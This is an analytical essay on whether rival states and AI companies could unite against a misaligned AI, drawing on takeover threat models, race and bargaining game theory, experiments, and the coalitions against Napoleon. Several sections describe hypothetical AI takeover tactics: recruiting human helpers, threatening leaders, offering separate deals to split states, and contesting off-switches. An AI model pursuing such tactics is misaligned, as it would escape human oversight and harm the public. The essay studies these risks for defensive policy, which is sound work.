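# Whether a divided humanity could mount a united defence against AI

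## What it would take for humanity to defend itself as one party

In the literature on AI risk, an AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over human society against people's wishes. The systems are usually misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and the public did not intend and would reject. Humanity has no government or army of its own, though writers on the subject tend to treat it as one side in a contest with AI and ask which side would win. Human power lies with about two hundred states, some of them nuclear-armed rivals, and increasingly with a handful of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. A united defence would require these states and companies to act on one agreed policy against a danger from AI, with none of them making a separate deal.

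A familiar argument that humans would lose compares them with chimpanzees. Humans are rather like chimpanzees but cleverer, and they now decide what happens to chimpanzees, so something cleverer than humans would decide what happens to humans. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that this is a single example. Its author knew of no general pattern of cleverer animals ruling less clever ones, and lions and leopards fairly often kill the chimpanzees that share their forests. Several commenters attribute human dominance to culture, since people store knowledge across generations and cooperate in very large groups. They argue that a human raised by chimpanzees would have little power over anything.

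If that is right, animals lose to humans largely because they cannot plan a campaign, bargain or form alliances against them. Humans could do all three against an AI, and they would also understand a good deal about it. Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) points out that people can already use physics, game theory and evolutionary theory to learn something about any future intelligence, such as the delay that the speed of light imposes on its communications, whereas chimpanzees have no comparable understanding of human politics or science. Grace (2023) disputes the common claim that a powerful AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. On Grace's rough sums, a colony of a million ants could clean a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, and people would gladly pay that if they could communicate with the ants. An AI could talk to humans, and even a message as crude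 as "go over there and we won't kill you" can leave both sides better off. Grace concedes that AI systems may eventually do everything humans can do, at which point humans would have less to sell than the ants have.

Each government, company and person can talk to the other side separately. An AI could make different offers to neighbouring states to get them to betray each other, which nobody could do with ant colonies. The ability to communicate that lets humans organise a defence therefore also lets an opponent break it up.

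### Beating everyone, or only enough of them

Holden Karnofsky, who published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the blog Cold Takes in 2022, thinks humanity might lose even if it united. He leaves aside why AI systems would attack and asks whether they could defeat "the combined forces of the entire world". His argument relies on the number of AI systems and does not require them to be smarter than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky supposes that the first human-level system, around 2036, takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The training computation would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the hardware used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and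 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

Karnofsky argues that spreading AI across many companies and governments, so that no one system could overpower the rest, would not protect humans if the AIs share goals that conflict with human ones and coordinate with each other. That is a large assumption and needs its own evidence. What matters, he says, is how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. But humanity's combined resources are only useful for its defence if somebody can command them. In his own account of how an attack might unfold, AIs use human helpers from the start. They recruit people to rent servers and buy property, perhaps by promising better treatment once the AIs are in charge. They threaten political leaders or chief executives. They might also strike a deal with a government to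 protect some territory, which other states would then hesitate to attack.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force with a modest advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes take over a large region, because it can find local factions willing to fight for it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and gave orders through him. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and again with local allies.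 Kokotajlo suggests picturing an AI takeover as a war between two groups of humans, in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers become the real rulers.

Kokotajlo opens with "I am not a historian", and critics quickly raised the serious objection that the conquistadors may have merely finished off societies that disease and disorder had already broken. Smallpox ravaged Mexico during the conquest, and an epidemic and a civil war had hit the Inca state before Pizarro reached the emperor. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three history books. He can point to Afonso, whose enemies suffered no plague, although Afonso took ports rather than empires.

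The objection weakens the claim that a small edge is enough more than it weakens the claim about factions. Cortés had already gained allies who resented Aztec rule on his first march inland, before smallpox broke out. Disease may well have made later allies easier to recruit. Three conquests from one part of Europe in one generation can't establish how often such attempts succeed, but they do show that counting soldiers is a poor way to predict who wins when many of them will change sides.

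The two arguments apply to AIs of different strength. Unity would help against an AI that could beat everyone at once only if people united early enough to stop anyone from building it. Human divisions could decide the outcome of a conflict with a weaker AI.

### Why rivals with a common danger may not cooperate

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each either hold back from building a dangerous AI or race, developing AI as fast as possible for fear that the other will get ahead. The invented numbers below show how good each result is, first for A and then for B.

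| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by one point in either case, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back. This is a collective action problem, in which each actor's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. Game theorists call this two-player version the prisoner's dilemma.

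The game changes if a state that races alone gets 2 instead of 4 because it ends up with an AI it cannot control. A then does best to hold back if B holds back, and still does best to race if B races. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player cooperates if it is sure enough that the other will. If A puts the chance that B holds back at q, then holding back is worth 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, while racing is worth 2 whatever B does. A should therefore hold back when q is above one half, whereas in the original table it should race whatever the value of q.

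The difference matters for policy. In an assurance game, inspections and credible reassurance may be all that the players need, while a prisoner's dilemma also calls for penalties or rewards that change the payoffs. Which game two states are in depends partly on what they believe about AI. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated sees the first table even if its rival sees the second, and a rival that knows this will race as well. (Formal models of AI races add the size of each side's lead and the chance of disaster.)

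With more than two players, there is also a temptation to free-ride, which means enjoying a protection that others provide without contributing one's share. It arises with public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be shut out of and that one person's use does not reduce. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses clean air as an example. If I pollute a little less, nobody will notice the difference, so I may leave the effort to others and breathe the same air. Free-riding remains a problem for two hundred states, whereas two parties who can agree to act together or not at all largely avoid it, since neither gets the benefit without doing its part.

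Garrett Cullity, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry (2025), separates cases where people must contribute a resource from cases where they must restrain themselves. Defence against AI involves both. Somebody has to pay for safety research, monitoring and secure computer systems, and everyone who could build a dangerous system has to refrain from doing so. Free-riding on the research leaves it underfunded. A breach of the restraint can undo everyone else's effort, so restraint is close to a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone.

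International relations scholars have two more terms for how states respond when a strong power appears. Balancing means joining others against the strongest power, and bandwagoning means joining it for safety or a share of the gains. The Aztecs' subjects who sided with Cortés thought they were balancing against the Aztecs, but they strengthened a power that proved more dangerous to them.

### Bargaining with an AI

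Humanity could also try to settle with a hostile AI instead of fighting it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the standard account of why two sides that could settle sometimes fight. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to it. In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20. Each has an even chance of winning the whole $100, so war is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each. Any split that gives each player more than $30 therefore makes both better off than fighting. More generally, if A wins with probability p, and the losses from war to A and B are c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

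Deals can still fail when both players are too confident. If both feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Agreement is impossible even if each puts its own chance of winning only slightly above 70 per cent, because each then expects more than $50 from war. Fearon adds that leaders could in principle correct such errors by sharing what they know, but they have reason to bluff, because a side that looks stronger gets better terms. His other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. He allows a third possibility, disputes over things that nobody can divide, but Powell (2006) argued that these are also commitment problems.

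Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He has in mind systems whose goals conflict with human goals, which can reason strategically, and which have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have as little need to bargain as a person stepping on an anthill. If each side has an even chance and war destroys a fifth of everything, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 of the total, to each. Any peace that gives each side between 40 and 60 per cent is better for both. (The upper limit for A is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), where d is the share destroyed; Goldstein's text omits the "1 −".)

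Goldstein thinks such a peace would be unusually hard to reach. One reason is that the odds of winning a war would be hard to estimate. A benchmark score does not translate into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and developers cannot fully explain how their systems reach decisions. Shared uncertainty would not by itself prevent a deal, but he expects the two sides to disagree about the odds, because they may analyse evidence differently and because many people will assume that an AI can never be more than a docile tool. A leader who believes that would consider human victory certain and see nothing to negotiate.

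Another reason is that AI systems keep improving. In an invented example, humans and an AI divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. Humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 5 per cent chance next year, and war destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 200, or 128 units, to the humans. If they keep the peace, the AI can insist on at least 76 units next year, because it could expect that much from a war, and humans will get at most 24. Even if the AI hands over all 100 units this year, humans finish with no more than 124, so they do better to attack. If the AI also promised them 40 units next year, both sides would do better than by fighting now. Humans would get 140 units, and the AI would get 60 rather than 32. But next year the AI could expect 76 from fighting, and humans cannot make it keep its promise. Goldstein notes that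 the most contested terms, such as an off-switch or a right to self-improvement, would themselves shift power to whichever side won them.

He also worries about how a war would escalate. Human enemies have sometimes kept wars limited by respecting what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious limits such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. These work best when both sides have something similar to lose, but an AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game. Each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these values, restraint is again the better choice only when a side thinks the other is more likely than not to show it.

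### Where one player becomes many

Every calculation in that model has two players. Fearon says in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject, and he sets aside leaders who profit from a war while others bear its costs. Goldstein likewise leaves out competition among special interests within a state, arguing that nobody can forecast it. This simplification is reasonable for showing that war is possible even between two rational sides, but it leaves out much of what would make a human defence difficult.

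Fearon's $100 example can be extended by dividing the human side into two equal states. Together they have an even chance against the AI and have settled for $50, or $25 each. The AI now offers the first state $35 to stand aside. The second, left alone with, say, a 10 per cent chance of winning, would lose money by fighting and has to accept almost nothing. The AI's share rises from $50 to about $65. The first state gains $10, but it keeps its $35 only as long as the AI chooses to pay, because it too would now have to fight alone.

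Goldstein discusses division as a weakness that humans might encourage among AIs. He borrows Schelling's image of a mob of twenty facing one man with six bullets. The mob can overpower him, but only if its members coordinate. The image applies equally well to humans facing an AI. Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities also depends on coordination, because a single state or company that ignored the cap could cause the power shift that the cap was meant to prevent. A single state could also wreck a settlement by attacking. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that several militaries can each start a very destructive war, and that a credible prospect of a takeover by an AI, or by a rival that controls one, might lead one of them to strike first.

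A united defence therefore needs agreement on the danger, restraint in building dangerous AI, and refusal of separate deals. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. States can agree that a technology might kill everyone and still develop it, as the first payoff table predicts. Restraint can mean a halt or only pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Either way, it has to cover everyone able to build a dangerous system. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, restraint also has to come before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

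Once a misaligned AI is strong enough to have something to offer, governments most urgently need to refuse separate deals with it. They could still unite against the AI after failing to prevent it, but even having kept a pause for years would not guarantee unity, because one of them might accept a good enough offer. Each government would have to decide whether to trust the AI, knowing that its rivals might be considering offers of their own.

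## What models and experiments say about rivals who share a danger

Whether two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how much each gains by getting ahead and how much danger it creates by hurrying. Researchers have used formal models of AI races to try to work out which game rivals face from more basic quantities, such as the speed of progress, the size of a lead and the yearly chance of a disaster. Experimenters have also put people in comparable positions, with a few pounds or euros at stake, to see what they do.

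### Cutting corners to finish first

The first formal model of an AI race appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

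The model's predictions are Nash equilibria, meaning sets of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger µ raises it, because capability then affects who wins more than cutting safety does.

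The formulas are longer when teams know their own capability or everybody's. With µ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large enough, because only weak teams then skimp on precautions and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger. A leading team that sees a rival just behind will drop precautions to stay ahead, which it would have no reason to do if it didn't know the rival was close.

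Each team in this model chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. No team can offer to slow down if a rival does, or threaten to speed up if a rival cheats.

### Two companies that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh allow such responses in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The two economists asked under what conditions profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. They wrote in September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies were publicly backing a slowdown.

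In the model, two companies each choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, meaning the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the level of safety. Once it exceeds that level, both companies face a hazard, which is a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The other company's capability does not affect the hazard, and a pause removes the hazard only once safety has caught up with the leader.

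A year of racing raises a company's own profit by a proportion α and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion β. If α is 10 per cent, β is 4 per cent and both companies race, each company's profit grows by 6 per cent a year. If g is 0.5 and both instead move at exactly the speed of safety, the strictest form of pacing, their profits grow by 3 per cent a year without any danger.

Suppose also that the hazard is the same however far capability has passed safety. If two companies' capability starts level with safety, their profits grow 3 percentage points faster each year when both race than when both pace, but racing exposes them to the hazard. Both are therefore better off pacing if the hazard exceeds 3 per cent, which is (1 − g)(α − β). If they discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, permanent pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or 14.3 times a year's current profit. Racing at a hazard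 of 4 per cent is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06 + 0.04), or 12.5 times a year's current profit.

Even so, two companies facing a 4 per cent hazard may go on racing. Suppose one company is slightly ahead, level with safety, and sure that its rival will race whatever happens. If it slows to the speed of safety for a year, it avoids a 4 per cent chance of disaster but loses 5 points of growth, which is (1 − g)α. Its rival's progress takes 4 points off its profit whether or not it slows. If the rival slowed down too, the leader would get 2 of those points back, and slowing would cost it only 3. At this hazard, slowing down therefore pays only if the rival does the same.

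The two cutoffs, 3 and 5 per cent in this example, separate three cases. Below 3 per cent, companies that start level with safety cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either could do better by racing for ever, however the other responded. Between 3 and 5 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. Above 5 per cent, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not, because a company in the lead would slow down in its own interest even if its rival kept racing.

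In the middle region, one company cannot bring about the better outcome by setting an example. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case, using different numbers, in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start.

The pacing equilibrium also requires companies to start in time. Two equally advanced companies that are somewhat ahead of safety research will pause until it catches up, but if they are too far ahead, they race. With the figures used here and a 4 per cent hazard, they would pause for at most about two years, because their profits stand still and the danger continues while they wait. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, since companies give up less growth by keeping to its pace. Raising g to 0.8 lowers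 the cutoffs to 1.2 and 2 per cent.

Some of the assumptions make the companies look more willing to cooperate than they would really be, and others make them look less willing. Safety advances by itself in the model, so the companies don't have to fund research and can't free-ride on each other's. But a disaster costs the companies only their profits. If they also cared about the people it harmed, they would pace at lower hazards, as the authors point out. Perhaps the assumption most favourable to cooperation is that both companies know the hazard and agree on it, since a pact needs both to think it worthwhile.

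### Secret progress and slow news

AI companies usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between developing a model and deploying it, which is when it starts to earn profits and rivals learn of it. A company can therefore break a pact undetected for the length of the lag. If the lag is L years, the company gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which is permanent if its rival responds by racing.

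Secrecy matters only in the middle region, where a pact lasts only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower cutoff no pact lasts, and above the upper one pacing survives any lag. Their formula gives a limit of about nine years for the example with a 4 per cent hazard, far longer than any AI company keeps a model to itself. At a hazard of 3.2 per cent, where pacing is barely worthwhile, the limit is about eighteen months. The limit also falls if the companies take more business from each other. If a year of racing raised a company's profit by 30 per cent and cut its rival's by 24, leaving their joint growth at 6 per cent, the limit at a 4 per cent hazard would fall from nine years to fourteen months.

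They conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to staff stationed at the company by an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. This seems to conflict with what Armstrong and colleagues found, but the teams in their model set their precautions only once, so they can use news of a close rival only to take more risk. Companies that keep watching each other can respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves.

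Even then, more transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can stop developing but can never start again. The hazard comes from development itself, so it disappears once both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but later than they would like. Suppose the hazard rises with capability and profits follow the first set of figures, 10 and 4 per cent. If the companies could make a binding agreement, they would stop when the hazard reached 6 per cent a year, the rate at which their profits grow when both keep developing. Without one, they continue until it reaches 10 per cent, because each compares the hazard with what it would gain if its rival stood still.

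If news that one company has stopped travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster. The outcome also depends on trust when each company suspects that the other might be a fanatic who will never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while two rational companies almost always stop when it is very high. Between these extremes, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each company would rather its rival stop first, and quicker news makes it less risky to wait for that. Stopping at once becomes the better choice again only when detection is very fast.

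### Racing at an expected loss

In the models of Fudenberg and Koh a large enough danger makes companies slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way the size of the danger has no such effect. Tan looks at two states that could each deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual work that people can. Deployment costs I. The AI works as intended with probability π, in which case it is worth V to whoever deployed it and nothing to the other. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are

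leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 1,000 and V is 100. The leader expects to lose 130 and the follower to lose 200, so each state wants to deploy first although both expect to lose. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. If D doubles to 2,000, the upper end rises to 512.5 and the lower end stays where it was. A worse catastrophe makes the region wider and deters nobody. (Tan's proof writes the width as the lower limit minus the upper one, which gives it the wrong sign, but the conclusion holds.)

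The arithmetic is correct, but much depends on the follower's line. Tan assumes there that if one state waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous AI, so waiting gains nothing. His comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys and both get 0, which is far better than losing 130. He defends the omission by arguing that rivals normally accelerate in a race already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players decide before the race begins and can settle on cooperation if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the first-mover advantage. The companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can also be in the middle of a race, but each can see the other slow down and adjust its own speed in response. Restraint in that model can also give safety research time to catch up, whereas Tan assumes the AI is equally likely to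 work whoever deploys it.

The two results therefore differ mainly over whether one side's restraint affects what the other side does. A government convinced that its rival will deploy regardless is in the situation Tan describes, and a higher estimate of the damage will not stop it from deploying and may even lead it to deploy sooner. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 85 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 80 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, it would expect to lose 160 by deploying an AI that earned it nothing, and 200 by letting the rival go first. Tan calls this advantage the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe.

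Tan suggests promising the loser of the race a share of the prize, which removes much of the reason to hurry. In the numerical example, the follower would need about 49 per cent of the prize for the suicide region to disappear. He also suggests making whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the damage, but this deters only those who expect someone to survive to enforce it.

### Groups with a target to reach

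The models assume that players calculate correctly and expect each other to do so. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues used a game about climate change to test how real people handle a shared danger. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later replication, describes the rules. Six players each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version of the game.

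About half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, but groups generally failed at the lower risks. An equal share of the target was €20 each, so a member of a successful group kept €20. If nobody in a group paid anything, each member could expect to keep €36 at a risk of 10 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and only €4 at 90 per cent. Failure was therefore sensible at 10 per cent and understandable at 50 per cent. At 90 per cent it was plainly a mistake for the group, yet about half the groups failed even though they could see what each member had paid so far. Most of the groups that failed came close, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, which left their members poorer than if they had never tried. These near misses point more to a dispute over who should pay the last few euros than to indifference.

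Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to raise. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, examined what happens when players don't know this. When players knew where the dangerous threshold lay, fear of crossing it made cooperation "virtually assured", even if they were uncertain how bad the consequences would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold lay.

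An invented example shows why. Ten players have €20 each, and each will lose €15 if their joint payments fall below a threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is €100 and nine players have paid €10, the tenth does better to pay €10 than to lose €15. If instead the threshold could be anywhere between €80 and €120, with every value equally likely, each extra euro within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 2.5 percentage points. That is worth 37.5 cents to the player who pays it and €3.75 to the group. If all ten pay €12, they are all safe and keep €8 each, against €5 if nobody pays. But each does best to let the others pay, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

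In this example cooperation becomes possible again once the range is less than €15 wide, because an extra euro then buys the person contributing it more than a euro's worth of protection. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) derives such a dividing line between cooperation and failure from theory. Better measurement may therefore achieve nothing until the uncertainty falls below that line, and then a great deal. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews the experiments and reports that people still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when no threshold exists.

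This is a problem for cooperation on AI, because nobody knows at what capability a misaligned system would become impossible to control, but it need not prevent cooperation. In *Racing to Ruin*, the companies do not know where disaster lies either, yet they can still stop in time because each watches and responds to the other. Governments could also agree on a limit, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities. Everyone would know where that limit was, but crossing it would not automatically cause a catastrophe, so governments would have to penalise violations themselves.

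### An AI race played for two pounds

In the experiment closest to the subject, pairs of people played an online game as rival technology companies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A winner then risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices,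 to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version.

The rules imply the following expected earnings for a player in a nine-round race, the average length, if both players stick to one choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
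| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the other player does. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so these versions resemble an assurance game. At 90 per cent, two players who both choose Safe could expect more than eight times the payoff of two who both choose Unsafe.

Players nevertheless chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and 64 per cent of the time when it was 10 per cent. The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results. Before collecting any data, they had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but the results did not show it. They had also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant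 link.

The other player's last move did seem to matter. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just done so, allowing for the state of the race and the player's own last choice. We would expect this pattern in an assurance game, where one careless round can lead to several more. But the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance in the kind of analysis they had planned in advance.

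The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. The difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han say that such results do not isolate cause and effect.

More important for a united defence, only a winner in this game could suffer the setback, and the loser kept whatever they had earned. The experiment therefore shows how people gamble when a rival is gaining on them, but not whether they would gamble the same way with the rival's life as well as their own.

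### From small groups to states and companies

All these games and models have few players. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, repeats a standard argument that restraint is harder with more players. Suppose racing earns a player 10 and does 60 of damage, spread evenly over everyone. With two players, each would bear 30 of the damage from its own racing and so holds back, but with ten, each would bear only 6 and so races. The argument fits pollution better than extinction, since a disaster that killed everyone would be just as bad for each victim however many there were. But with many developers, one developer's restraint would still remove less of the danger.

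Milinski told IPS News that "as groups get larger, cooperation goes down". He worried that even small groups of university students, who understood the problem and had simple rules to follow, cooperated successfully only half the time. Group size is less of an obstacle if everybody can see what everybody else is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh say their argument for stopping applies to any number of companies under perfect observation, because each one that stops knows the rest will see it and follow. Perfect observation would be hard to achieve with twenty companies in several countries.

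States talk to each other constantly, an advantage that most experimental subjects lack. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell each other how they felt and what they expected did better, even in culturally mixed groups. Committed free riders ignored the messages, and the gain came from cooperative players, who were less inclined to give up when the group fell behind. The comparison with diplomacy is loose, since a message from a fellow student is easier to believe than one from a rival government with a reason to bluff.

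A student in a laboratory also decides alone, for a small sum, about a risk that the instructions state as a percentage. A head of government has to satisfy ministers, generals and voters, and a chief executive has to satisfy investors. Any of them may think the danger is imaginary. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the results. Leaders might be more careful with their countries than students are with €40, or less careful if they expected to gain from winning while in office and the disaster to come after they had left.

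The most serious gap is that the danger in all these models and experiments is a probability, not an opponent that can offer players deals. No player could gain safety or a larger share by helping the disaster along, and none had to wonder whether another player had already done so. The results are therefore relevant to whether rivals would hold back from building a dangerous AI, but hardly at all to whether they would refuse separate deals with it once it exists.

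## The coalitions against Napoleon

Between 1792 and 1815 the governments of Europe shared a dangerous enemy that was willing to negotiate with any of them. Revolutionary France, which Napoleon Bonaparte ruled from 1799, fought seven coalitions by the usual count. It outlasted the first five by beating their members in battle and making peace with them one at a time. The sixth took Paris in 1814, and the seventh beat Napoleon at Waterloo in 1815. The three great land powers, Austria, Prussia and Russia, did not all have armies in the field against France at the same time until August 1813.

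### Separate deals, 1795 to 1807

Prussia was the first great power to leave the coalition. It had promised Britain in 1793 not to stop fighting without British agreement, and in 1794 it took British and Dutch money to keep an army in the field. By early 1795 the French had overrun the Dutch Republic and held the west bank of the Rhine. In the Peace of Basel that April, Prussia left its small territories there in French hands, and France secretly promised it land east of the river if France kept the west bank for good. A further agreement made northern Germany neutral under Prussian protection. Prussia was almost bankrupt and wanted its troops in the east, where Russia and Austria were dividing what remained of Poland. It gained Warsaw and stayed at peace with France for eleven years. In that time, though, France defeated Austria three times, and Prussia had no Austrian help when it fought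 France in 1806.

Austria held out until 1797, when Bonaparte, then a general, marched to within about 100 miles of Vienna. Under the Treaty of Campo Formio it gave up Belgium and Lombardy and received most of the Venetian Republic, a neutral state that Bonaparte had just overthrown. Belgium was far away and hard to defend while Venice was next door, so the exchange had some appeal for Austria even without the pressure of the French army. The treaty also deprived Britain of its last major ally. Austria returned to the war in 1799 alongside Britain and Russia. Russia quarrelled with its partners and withdrew, and the French won at Marengo and Hohenlinden. In 1801 Austria settled again, at Lunéville, rather than fight on without a strong ally on the continent. It kept Venice but lost Tuscany, which the emperor's brother had ruled. After Austria's next defeat, in 1805, Napoleon took Venice as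 well and gave Tyrol to Bavaria.

Hanover, a German state on Prussia's border, belonged to the British king, and French troops had occupied it in 1803. In the summer of 1805 Napoleon offered it to Prussia in return for an alliance. Prussia hesitated, and in November it agreed with Russia to join the third coalition if Napoleon rejected Prussian mediation. Before Prussia acted, Napoleon crushed the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. The Prussian envoy, who had come with an ultimatum, accepted Hanover instead. Refusing would have meant fighting the French while Austria was asking for peace and Russia was in retreat. In exchange Prussia had to hand over some smaller territories and close its ports to British ships, so Britain declared war on it. A few months later Prussia learned that Napoleon was offering Hanover back to Britain. It went to war in the autumn of 1806 while its Russian allies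 were still far away, and Napoleon's forces beat both its main armies on a single day, at Jena and Auerstedt.

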